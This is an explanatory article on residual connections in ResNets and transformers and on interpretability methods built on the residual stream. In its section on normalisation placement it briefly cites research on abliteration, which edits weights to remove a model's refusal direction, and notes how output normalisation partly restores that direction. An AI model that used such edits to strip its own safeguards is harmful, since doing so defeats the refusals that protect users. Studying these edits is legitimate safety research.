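# The residual stream and skip connections in transformers and ResNets

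## What does the update x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l) mean in a ResNet and in a transformer?

In a deep neural network with skip connections, each layer adds to a running sum instead of replacing it. A common claim is that this lets distant layers work with one shared representation, whereas a network without skip connections has to re-encode all its information at every layer.

Residual networks (ResNets) and transformers both use this design. ResNets appeared in 2015 as image classifiers. Transformers appeared in 2017 as translation systems and now underlie large language models.

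### Layers, states and the update

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in an image or a piece of text as numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives using its own weights, with a simple non-linear function as part of the calculation, and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights. A program runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the output is with a single number (the loss), calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes. It repeats this process many times.

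The input to layer $l$ is the state $x_l$, a vector. A vector is an ordered list of $d$ numbers, or equivalently an arrow in $d$-dimensional space. At each layer, a transformer has one state vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a ResNet has one for each position in the image. In gpt-oss-120b, a language model with public weights, $d$ is 2880 and there are 36 layers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

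In the simplest kind of network the next state is whatever the layer computes:

$$x_{l+1} = F_l(x_l)$$

Nothing in $x_l$ survives unless $F_l$ reproduces it. This is a skipless network; the ResNet papers use the word "plain". With skip connections the rule becomes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

The skip connection, also called a residual connection, is the path that carries $x_l$ unchanged past the layer to the addition. $F_l(x_l)$ is the residual update, and it is added to $x_l$ entry by entry. If the state is (2, −1, 0.5) and the layer's output is (0, 0.3, 0), the next state is (2, −0.7, 0.5). The first and third entries are unchanged because the layer's output is 0 there. After $L$ layers, the state is $x_0$ plus all the updates. The next section starts from this sum to explain the "residual stream".

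The word "residual" refers to what remains of a layer's ideal output after subtracting the input. If the ideal output for input $x$ is $H(x)$, the skip connection already supplies $x$, so training only has to fit $F$ to the difference, $H(x) - x$. The word misleads people. In *Patterns and Messages*, a series of blog posts on transformers, McCormick admits to having long taken it to mean that a little residue of the input gets mixed back into the output.

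### Where the idea came from

Researchers first wanted paths around layers because very deep networks were hard to train. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, gave every layer a gate $T(x)$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state:

$$y = H(x)\cdot T(x) + x\cdot(1 - T(x))$$

Where the gate is near 0 the input passes through, and where it is near 1 the layer acts as an ordinary one. Training started with the gates mostly set to pass the input through. The experiment compared highway and plain networks of 10 to 100 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with roughly equal numbers of weights and a random search of 40 runs for good training settings. The plain networks did very well at 10 layers and got much worse as depth grew. The highway networks did not get worse, and the 100-layer one ended with about a tenth of the training loss of the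 10-layer one. Since that only matched the 10-layer plain network, the experiment showed that depth had stopped doing harm but not that it helped.

Later that year He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, dropped the gate and simply added the input back. They had run into what they called the degradation problem. They trained networks on ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand categories, at two depths, with and without skip connections. These are the percentages of the validation images (a separate set of 50,000) that each network put in the wrong category:

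| Depth | Without skip connections | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 layers | 28.54 | 25.03 |

The skip connections in this comparison have no weights of their own, so the two networks in each row are the same size.

Without skip connections, the 34-layer network did worse than the 18-layer one, and its training error was higher throughout training. Overfitting doesn't explain this. A network overfits when it has too much freedom and fits the quirks of its training examples, which gives it a low error on those examples but a high error on new ones.

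Nor can the cause be that the deeper network is unable to represent a good solution. Take the trained 18-layer network and insert 16 more layers, each of which copies its input to its output. The result has 34 layers and exactly the error of the original. So weights at least that good exist, and training did not find them. He and colleagues tried three times as many training steps and the problem remained. (Why training fails in this way is a separate question, which a later section takes up; they thought vanishing gradients, the usual suspect, an unlikely cause.)

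"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" also reports a result that does look like overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a ResNet with 1202 layers had a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a ResNet with 110 layers.

The copying construction motivates the residual form because a stack of non-linear layers apparently has trouble learning to copy its input. With a skip connection, copying is the default, and a layer with nothing useful to contribute needs only weights near zero. To support this, He and colleagues measured how strongly the layers of trained CIFAR-10 networks responded. The responses were generally smaller in ResNets than in plain networks, and smaller still in deeper ResNets. This is consistent with layers making many small adjustments, but it does not establish that small adjustments are why training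 succeeds. In the table, skip connections made almost no difference to the final error at 18 layers, where they only sped up the early part of training.

### The ResNet block

In ResNet papers, "34 layers" means 34 individual layers of weights. In the update rule, each layer $l$ is a block of two or three convolutions with one skip connection around it. The 34-layer network has 16 of these blocks.

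A convolution computes each position of its output from a small patch of neighbouring positions in its input, often 3×3, with the same weights everywhere in the image. Two other operations go with it. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each of the $d$ entries so that, over the batch of images in the current training step, the entry has mean 0 and variance 1, and then applies a learned scale and shift. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The 2015 block runs as follows:

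1. convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU;
2. convolution, batch normalisation;
3. add the state $x_l$ that entered the block;
4. ReLU.

The first two steps are $F_l$. The fourth step spoils the recursion, because the block really computes

$$x_{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_l + F_l(x_l))$$

and whatever the sum holds below zero is lost. The damage is often slight. Every state has already been through a ReLU and so has no negative entries, which means the cut only bites where an update is more negative than the state is positive. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, looked at how often this happened. In a 164-layer network the weights soon settled so that the sums mostly stayed above zero. With 1000 layers the truncation was more frequent.

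The recursion also breaks where the resolution changes. A ResNet for ImageNet halves the height and width of its grid several times and doubles $d$ each time, for instance from 56×56 positions with 64 numbers each to 28×28 positions with 128. There $x_l$ and $F_l(x_l)$ have different shapes and cannot be added. The skip connection can either skip every other position in each direction and pad the missing entries with zeros, or use a projection, $x_{l+1} = W_s x_l + F_l(x_l)$, where $W_s$ is a learned matrix (the final ReLU still follows). The choice mattered little for the 34-layer network, whose error was 25.03% with zero-padding, 24.52% with projections where the shape changes, and 24.19% with projections on every skip connection. But the state no longer passes through unchanged, and He and colleagues concede that their derivation does not strictly hold at these blocks. An ImageNet network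 has three of them and a CIFAR network has two. The running sum of a ResNet is therefore a few sums in a row, one per resolution, with a conversion between them.

The 2016 paper repaired the ReLU problem by reordering the block. The obvious fix, to move the last ReLU from after the addition to just before it, made matters worse: the error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.61% to 7.84%. After that change $F_l$ can output nothing below zero, so the sum can only grow. What worked was to put batch normalisation and ReLU *in front of* each convolution, an arrangement called pre-activation:

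$$F_l(x) = W_2 * \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(W_1 * \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(x))))$$

Here $*$ is convolution and BN is batch normalisation. No operation is now applied to the skip path between one addition and the next, so $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$ holds exactly within each resolution. On CIFAR-10 the error fell from 6.61% to 6.37% with 110 layers, from 5.93% to 5.46% with 164, and from 7.61% to 4.92% with 1001 (4.62% with smaller training batches).

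The gain is largest in the deepest network, as one would expect if the problem was damage that accumulates from block to block. However, the clean path probably doesn't explain all of the gain. The 164-layer pre-activation network ended with a slightly higher training loss than the original design but made fewer errors on the test images. He and colleagues attribute this to a regularising effect of batch normalisation, because the new order normalises the input of every convolution. At 1001 layers, the new design clearly improved training itself. Its training loss fell quickly from the start, while the original design's fell slowly.

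### The transformer block

A transformer layer has two parts, attention and an MLP, each with its own skip connection. The original transformer, a translation model introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), kept $d$ at 512 in every layer so that each part's output could be added to its input. Transformers for language therefore have no equivalent of a ResNet's changes in resolution.

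Attention moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's state by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token (in a language model, only the token itself and those before it), divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. A layer does this several times in parallel, in what are called heads, and one more matrix combines the heads' outputs into a vector of $d$ numbers.

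The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each token separately, whereas attention is the communication between tokens (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024, *Formulation*). The MLP multiplies the state by a matrix that makes it longer, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings it back to $d$ numbers. In the 2017 transformer, the longer vector had 2048 entries. Many current models replace the single MLP with a mixture of experts, a large set of MLPs from which the layer picks a few for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, it picks 4 out of 128.

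The last ingredient is layer normalisation. For a vector $v$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over its own $d$ entries, it is

$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = \gamma\,\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

with a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, one number of each per entry. Unlike batch normalisation it looks at one vector at a time. Most recent language models have a simpler relative, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

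With N for either kind of normalisation, a transformer layer in its most common present-day form makes two updates:

$$u_l = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{N}(x_l))$$
$$x_{l+1} = u_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{N}(u_l))$$

Put the first line into the second and the layer has the same shape as a ResNet block:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l), \qquad F_l(x_l) = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{N}(x_l)) + \mathrm{MLP}_l\big(\mathrm{N}(x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{N}(x_l)))\big)$$

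Here $F_l$ includes the layer's own normalisation. Some authors treat attention and the MLP as separate steps, which gives $2L$ updates for $L$ layers. Either way, the notation omits the dependence of one token's update on the states of other tokens through attention, so $F_l$ is strictly a function of the whole sequence.

### Before or after the addition

The equations above normalise what goes *into* attention and the MLP. This is the pre-norm arrangement. The 2017 transformer normalised *after* each addition, which is post-norm:

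$$x_{l+1} = \mathrm{LN}(x_l + F_l(x_l))$$

In the rest of this section, a step is one sublayer, either attention or MLP. The skip connection is still there, but every step normalises the sum, which rescales the old content along with the new.

Suppose the entries of $x_0$ and of every update are random and uncorrelated, with standard deviation 1. Under post-norm, each sum then has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ and normalisation divides it by $\sqrt{2}$, so $x_0$ shrinks by a factor of 0.71 per step and about 3% of it is left after ten steps. Under pre-norm, $x_0$ stays at full size while the sum around it grows. After ten steps the sum has standard deviation $\sqrt{11}$, about 3.3, and $x_0$ is about 30% of that. The updates of a trained network are not random and uncorrelated, so the exact percentages mean little, but the contrast between exponential decay and slow dilution comes from the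 form of the update.

In trained models, the state's length does tend to increase with depth. *The Unseen Bias* (2025), a study of models that process images and text together, calls this a well-documented side effect of having no normalisation on the main path. For this reason pre-norm transformers normalise the final state before predicting. In Llama 3, the layers' normalisations sit on the side branches, and only the final one acts on the sum. McCormick, who uses Llama 3 for his examples, writes that normalisation blocks "interrupt" the stream and should be drawn on top of it, which is right for post-norm transformers but, in Llama 3, only for the final normalisation.

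The field moved to pre-norm mostly because it is easier to train. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a post-norm model to translate German into English. They used warm-up, which means starting with tiny weight changes and slowly increasing their size. The model scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, but only 8.45 when trained without warm-up. They traced this to very large gradients near the output at the start of training, and found that pre-norm models could reach comparable results without warm-up. Kaiming He and colleagues had seen something similar in ResNets four years earlier. When they moved batch normalisation to after the addition, the error of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.61% to 8.17%.

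More recent evidence points the same way. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) tried over a thousand training configurations for post-norm across three scales, about three times as many as for pre-norm, and still found post-norm harder to tune throughout. Whether pre-norm keeps its advantage at larger scales depends on how one extrapolates. Post-norm eventually overtakes pre-norm beyond the tested range if each design's fitted curve is allowed to level off at its own minimum loss, but pre-norm stays ahead if both share the same minimum.

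### What current models do

*The Unseen Bias* calls pre-norm the de facto standard for large language models, and model reports and comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this. OpenAI says that both gpt-oss models use pre-norm. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which examined the normalisation weights of 16 pretrained models, also lists Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B as pre-norm. Copying between models may have helped pre-norm spread. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) counted 48 language-model architectures that joined Hugging Face's widely used code library in 2025, and 39 of them take at least two of their three core blocks from another model, most often Llama. Part of this reuse comes from how the library's maintainers write code, and the count does not cover where each model places its normalisation.

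The exceptions are easy to misread, since "post-norm" now has two meanings. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, from Google and the Allen Institute for AI, normalise the *output* of attention and of the MLP, and some authors call this post-norm. But they do it before the addition. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of editing models so that they stop refusing requests, draws the distinction explicitly. In the table, $M$ is either attention or the MLP:

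| Arrangement | Next state | Does $x$ pass through unchanged? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm (2017) | $\mathrm{N}(x + M(x))$ | No | Original transformer, BERT |
| Pre-norm | $x + M(\mathrm{N}(x))$ | Yes | gpt-oss, Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 |
| Sandwich norm | $x + \mathrm{N}(M(\mathrm{N}(x)))$ | Yes | Gemma 2, 3 and 4, Trinity Large |
| Output norm | $x + \mathrm{N}(M(x))$ | Yes | OLMo 2, Olmo 3.1 |

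Google's Gemma 1 was pre-norm, and every later Gemma generation has the sandwich form, according to *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a refinement that starts the scale $\gamma$ of the outer normalisation at $1/\sqrt{L}$. If the updates are unrelated, their sum then starts out at about the same size whatever the number of layers, which limits the growth that plain pre-norm allows.

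The update $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$ holds exactly in the last three rows of the table, because the normalisation is part of $F_l$. The differences between these rows matter when you want to control what a layer adds to the sum. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* removes a chosen direction from a layer's output by editing the layer's last weight matrix. In Gemma and OLMo models, a normalisation follows that matrix, and unless its scale $\gamma$ is the same for every entry, it puts some of the direction back before the output reaches the sum.

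At least one current large model, DeepSeek-V4, replaces the plain update with one that keeps several parallel copies of the state and mixes them with learned weights between layers (DeepSeek, 2026).

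## What is the residual stream in mechanistic interpretability?

Start from $x_0$ and apply the update $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$ repeatedly. After one layer the state is $x_0 + F_0(x_0)$, after two it is $x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1(x_1)$, and after $L$ layers it is

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(x_l)$$

In a language model, $x_0$ is the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table with one entry per token. (GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position.) Every other term is the output of one layer.

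Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes and how, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the sequence of states at one token position the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself and only holds the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. Each layer affects later layers by adding to this sum, so they describe the stream as a communication channel.

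The sum can also be split within each layer, into the contributions of individual attention heads and neurons. Attention is usually described as joining the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplying it by an output matrix. Multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the products gives the same answer, so each head adds to the stream separately. An MLP's output is likewise a sum over its neurons, each of which contributes its activation, a single number, times a fixed vector. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, so the model's final state at any position is the sum of the embeddings, 144 head outputs, 36,864 neuron outputs, and a few constant vectors.

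All of this requires a skip path that is changed only by addition, so the sum does not hold for post-norm transformers or the 2015 ResNet, and in a pre-activation ResNet it holds only within each resolution.

### Reading, writing and virtual weights

"Reading" and "writing" are metaphors for matrix multiplications. An attention head reads by multiplying the state by its query, key and value matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. In GPT-2 small, each of these turns 768 numbers into 64. An MLP reads by multiplying the state by an input matrix $W_I$. To write, a head or MLP multiplies its result by an output matrix $W_O$, and the network adds the resulting vector of $d$ numbers to the stream.

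Because a head's matrices are so narrow, it reads from and writes to only small parts of the stream, called subspaces. A subspace is everything you can reach by combining a given set of directions. For example, two directions in ordinary space span a plane. A GPT-2 head can write only within a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768 dimensions, and its value matrix reads from only 64 directions, discarding anything perpendicular to them. Two heads can therefore use the same stream without affecting each other if one writes where the other doesn't read. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared the heads in one layer of a language model, several of which attend to the previous token, and found that these heads mostly write to different subspaces.

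The embedding and each layer's output stay in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels them. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) found that the states in the language model Gemma-2-2B switch from resembling the current token to resembling the next one only at around layer 17 of 26.

Now suppose layer $a$ writes $W_O^a z$, where $z$ is the vector of its neurons' activations, and a later layer $b$ reads the stream with $W_I^b$. The state that $b$ reads is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term. The part of $b$'s reading that comes from $a$ is

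$$W_I^b\,(W_O^a z) = (W_I^b W_O^a)\,z$$

Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_I^b W_O^a$ the virtual weights between the two layers. It acts like weights connecting $a$ directly to $b$, even when twenty layers lie between them, and you can calculate it without running the model. If the product is zero, $b$ receives nothing directly from $a$.

Between two attention heads there are three such products, because the later head has three read matrices. A change to its queries or keys changes which tokens it attends to, and a change to its values changes what it copies from them. The best-known example is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. It needs an earlier head that writes, at each position, which token came just before. The induction head's key matrix reads this, so its keys can match on the preceding token.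 Elhage and colleagues found this connection in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. (They later corrected a bug in their diagram of that model, which had hidden some of the other connections between heads.)

Every layer normalises the state before reading it, which slightly complicates the analysis. Most of this operation is a fixed linear map, which one can combine with the read matrix. The remaining step divides the state by its size, which varies from token to token. This scales everything the layer reads at a given token by the same factor, so the virtual weights still give the relative sizes of what it reads from different writers at that token.

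### A worked example

A simple example is a residual stream with $d = 3$, no normalisation and two layers of one neuron each. The state starts at $x_0 = (1, 0, 0)$.

Layer 0 computes $F_0(x) = \max(0,\; r_0 \cdot x)\, w_0$, with $r_0 = (1,0,0)$ and $w_0 = (0,2,0)$, so it reads the first entry and writes to the second. It reads 1 and adds $(0,2,0)$, which gives $x_1 = (1,2,0)$.

Layer 1 reads the second entry and has a threshold of 1: $F_1(x) = \max(0,\; r_1 \cdot x - 1)\, w_1$, with $r_1 = (0,1,0)$ and $w_1 = (0,-1,3)$. The second entry is 2, so the layer's activation is 1 and it adds $(0,-1,3)$, which gives $x_2 = (1,1,3)$.

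The virtual weight from layer 0 to layer 1 is $r_1 \cdot w_0 = 2$. The embedding contributes nothing to what layer 1 reads, because $r_1 \cdot x_0 = 0$, so layer 1 responds only to what layer 0 wrote.

A language model's last step is to multiply the final state by an output matrix, the unembedding, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The results are scores called logits, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Say that some token's row is $u = (0.5, 1, 1)$. Its logit is $u \cdot x_2 = 4.5$, and since $x_2$ is a sum, the logit splits into one term per writer:

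| Writer | What it added | Its part of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| Layer 0 | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| Layer 1 | (0, −1, 3) | 2 |
| Total | (1, 1, 3) | 4.5 |

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into a sum of terms, one for each component that writes to the residual stream. In a real model, the final normalisation comes between the last residual stream state and the unembedding. The method divides every term by the number that the normalisation divided by in that run, so the terms still add up to the logit.

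The sum has thousands of terms, so it matters how one counts them. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counted the contributions of neurons and attention outputs in 18 language models and found that much of the sum cancels. In the median model, the contributions pushing against the predicted token added up to seven times the net result (for example, +8 and −7 sum to 1). Between 3,000 and 200,000 contributions accounted for a prediction when ranked by absolute size, but only dozens did when measured against the net. In the main model, 53 components carried 90% of a prediction, and keeping only eight at that position while setting all the others there to zero was enough to produce the same token. All of these counts come from the same exact sum, so the sum's exactness doesn't determine which components "explain" a prediction.

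### Why the channel is crowded

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are components using it. An MLP typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the layers above contain another 100 times as many that can read their output. A stream with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so the neurons can't each have a direction perpendicular to all the others.

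The residual stream can hold many more directions than it has dimensions if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04. A component that reads along one direction picks up only a little of what is written along the other, but this interference adds up when there are thousands of writers. Interpretability researchers use the term superposition for representing more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also suspected that some components free up space by reading what an earlier component wrote and adding its negative. Their evidence was that some neurons have read and write vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions.

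A wider residual stream may relieve the pressure on its capacity less than expected. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) set aside the few directions closest to the prediction and estimated that, in every model, only 33 to 65 of the thousands of remaining dimensions were effectively active on a test prompt. The two widest models ($d = 8192$) had 36.0 and 42.5, while the gpt-oss models ($d = 2880$) were at the top of the range. However, the directions with the most variation dominate this kind of estimate, so it could miss many faint signals.

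### Rotating the whole stream changes nothing

Let $R$ be a rotation of $d$-dimensional space, so that $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix. Replace every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding table, by $R W_O$. Replace every matrix that reads from it, including the unembedding, by $W_I R^\top$. The first state is now $R x_0$. Each layer reads

$$W_I R^\top (R x) = W_I x$$

which is what it read before. It therefore calculates the same activations and writes the same vector as before, rotated by $R$. The state is $R x_l$ at every layer, the unembedding undoes the rotation at the end, and the outputs are identical.

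Suppose we apply the rotation that sends $(a, b, c)$ to $(-b, a, c)$ to the worked example. The embedding becomes $(0,1,0)$, layer 0 writes $(-2,0,0)$, and layer 1's read direction becomes $(-1,0,0)$. Layer 1 still reads 2, and it writes $(1,0,3)$. The final state is $(-1,1,3)$, the token's row is $(-1, 0.5, 1)$, and the logit is again 4.5.

RMSNorm doesn't interfere with rotation, because it divides by a multiple of the vector's length, which rotation leaves unchanged. Its learned scale $\gamma$ does treat the entries separately, but it can be multiplied into the read matrix that follows. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$, so with LayerNorm the argument holds only for rotations that keep this direction fixed. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the same $R$ must apply to the embeddings, all the layers and the unembedding. *Off-Axis,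 On Purpose* (2026) notes that the freedom to rotate also disappears if a matrix that reads from or writes to the stream has to stay fixed, such as a frozen unembedding.

The architecture gives no special meaning to any individual entry of the state, which Elhage and colleagues describe as the stream having no privileged basis. Training the same model twice should then give two streams that differ by an arbitrary rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found roughly this in nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model. The test used a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild states from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. An autoencoder fitted to the first copy failed completely on the others, but a single rotation matrix per pair of models let it rebuild 85% to 99% of the variance. The individual directions matched less well, with agreement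 on when each was active rising from at most 0.07 to between 0.25 and 0.44.

Trained models deviate from the theory because some individual entries behave unlike random directions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, and rules out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, which gives the axes a special role. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports this explanation: a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam had no special entries.

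### Channels between attention heads

If layers communicate through subspaces, the connections should be visible in a trained model's virtual weights. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested this on GPT-2 small, using a task for which earlier work had identified the heads involved. In an example prompt, John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". One group of heads detects that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this information to lower a mover head's attention to the repeated name. The mover head copies the name it attends to most.

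They used the composition score from Elhage and colleagues, which is the size of the virtual weights relative to the size of the two matrices:

$$CS(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_1\rVert_F\,\lVert W_2\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. On whole heads the score was mostly noise, and pairs known to interact scored no higher than random ones. Merullo and colleagues then used the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into pieces that each read along one direction and write along one direction. A GPT-2 head has 64 such pieces, and a few of them stood out. One piece of an inhibition head in layer 8 had a score with the mover head that was five standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's pieces.

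Weights can look connected without affecting the model's behavior, so the researchers also edited the model. Deleting the highest-scoring piece of a single inhibition head generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%. In one head, pushing the output one way along its single direction made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and pushing it the other way made it avoid the second. This happened whichever names were used, so the channel carries a name's position.

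They then used the channel to explain the model's failures on a task where the prompt lists some objects and repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. Three directions from the inhibition heads span a three-dimensional space, and different regions of it steer the mover head to different items in the list. As the list grows, the regions become crowded and shrink, and at nine or ten items they start to break up. Setting the state to the region for the correct item raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%, and on eight objects to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model gets with four. Because this intervention uses the right answer to choose the region, it shows that the space controls the choice, but not that the model could find the right region by itself.

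The method found low-dimensional channels into queries and values but not into keys, so it missed the induction-head connection. It also relied on existing knowledge of GPT-2 small and couldn't handle rotary position encoding. Most current models use this encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, handle rotary position encoding by moving the rotation from the matrices into the token states. For a given head and prompt, their method splits the state by which component wrote each part, then by the directions of the head's query-key matrix. The contributions of these pieces add up to the head's attention score before the softmax (the step that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1). The method then removes pieces until the head stops attending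 to the token in question. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, most of the signals it found used a single direction. An automated labelling procedure found a consistent plain-language description for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) calculated the composition score for every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models, including neurons, with up to $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ pairs per model. By chance, when one side's subspace points in a random direction, the squared score averages $1/d$. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs were far from this level, some strongly connected and others less connected than random matrices would be. The map picked out the known induction heads without any information about what they do. It also identified a two-dimensional subspace,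 and removing it destroyed 82% to 96% of the ability to continue repeated sequences in six models. Because the map uses only the weights, it shows which connections are possible but not how often the model uses them.

Which connections look strongest also depends heavily on how one measures the overlap. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue that the composition score gives too much weight to a matrix's largest directions. Their alternative, the projection kernel, uses only the angles between subspaces. Over all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the rank correlations between the two measures are 0.84 to 0.89, but they fall to between −0.25 and 0.19 among the pairs that either measure puts in its top 3%.

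In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger model, Llama-70B. They took the query vectors of a few middle-layer heads from a prompt asking for, say, the fruit in a list, and inserted them into a prompt with a different list and question. The model then picked the item that matched the original question in 86% of cases. When the original question asked about rhymes instead of categories, it did so in 4%, so these heads carry information about what words mean but not how they sound.

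### Hewitt's objection

Elhage and colleagues write that the stream has "a deeply linear structure". John Hewitt disputes this in a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, by asking what the stream is supposed to be linear in.

The residual stream is linear in the layers' contributions, since the state at layer $l$ is the sum of $x_0$ and all the earlier updates. But adding a vector $v$ to the state at some layer, as people do when they try to steer a model, doesn't change the final state by $v$ or by a simple function of $v$, because every later layer reads the altered state and produces a different update. Activation functions and normalisation make the changes in these updates non-linear, and attention brings in information from other tokens.

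A network without skip connections can also be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs. Its state at layer $l$ is 1 times the latest output plus 0 times each earlier one. Hewitt argues that if "linear" only means that the state is a weighted sum, then every network is linear, and calling transformers linear is uninformative.

He also doesn't accept that layers read and write linearly. An MLP begins with a matrix multiplication, but that doesn't make the whole function linear. A layer ignores whatever lies outside its read subspace, but this is trivial for an MLP whose input matrix has full rank, because nothing lies outside. He says the MLP's output isn't even linear in the neurons' activations, because a normalisation follows. This is true of models that normalise an MLP's output, such as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, but in pre-norm models the MLP's contribution is linear in its activations.

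Hewitt concludes that the architecture by itself gives no support to methods such as steering vectors or the logit lens (which applies the unembedding to an intermediate state), so they have to be justified by experiments. He accepts that adding vectors to the stream often has the intended effect, and suggests that skip connections may make functions that behave this way easier to learn.

### What the sum does and does not allow

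The objection is right about interventions, as the worked example with two neurons shows. Direct attribution assigns 2 of the logit's 4.5 to layer 0, but deleting layer 0's write lowers the logit by 4, to 0.5, because layer 1 then reads 0, stays below its threshold and writes nothing. The effect is also not proportional to the change, since adding $(0,-1,0)$ to $x_1$ lowers the logit by 3 and adding $(0,-2,0)$ lowers it by 4.

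A skipless network differs from a residual one in that its earlier layers have weight 0 in the sum that gives the final state. That state is just the last layer's output, so attributing the logit to that layer is correct but uninformative. In a residual network, the sum has a term for every head and every neuron in the model. Hewitt grants that a model's predictions depend log-linearly on the last state, meaning that the logits are a linear function of the state once it is normalised. Direct logit attribution combines this with the unrolled sum to calculate exactly what each component added directly to the score in one forward pass, meaning one run of the model on one input. The same reasoning can split anything a later component reads, such as a neuron's input or an attention score, into contributions from each earlier component. This doesn't require the layers to be linear, because it takes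 their outputs as given.

Elhage and colleagues made a stronger claim about the small models they studied, and for those models it was justified. If you run an attention-only transformer once, record its attention patterns and hold them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens, ignoring normalisation. You can then expand this function into a sum over all the paths from input to output. They say this doesn't carry over to MLPs, because their activation functions are nonlinear.

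How far a real model departs from linearity has to be measured. Oskin reports that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear map of the layer's input. This may help explain why steering often works, though the remaining quarter can still determine the output.

A component's direct contribution to the output can be a misleading prediction of what happens when the component is deleted, because later layers often make up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If deleting the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this compensation in a 32-layer model, where it peaks at layer 23. In early layers, the discrepancy is reversed. Deletions there have large total effects but almost no direct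 ones, since early layers mostly work through the layers above them.

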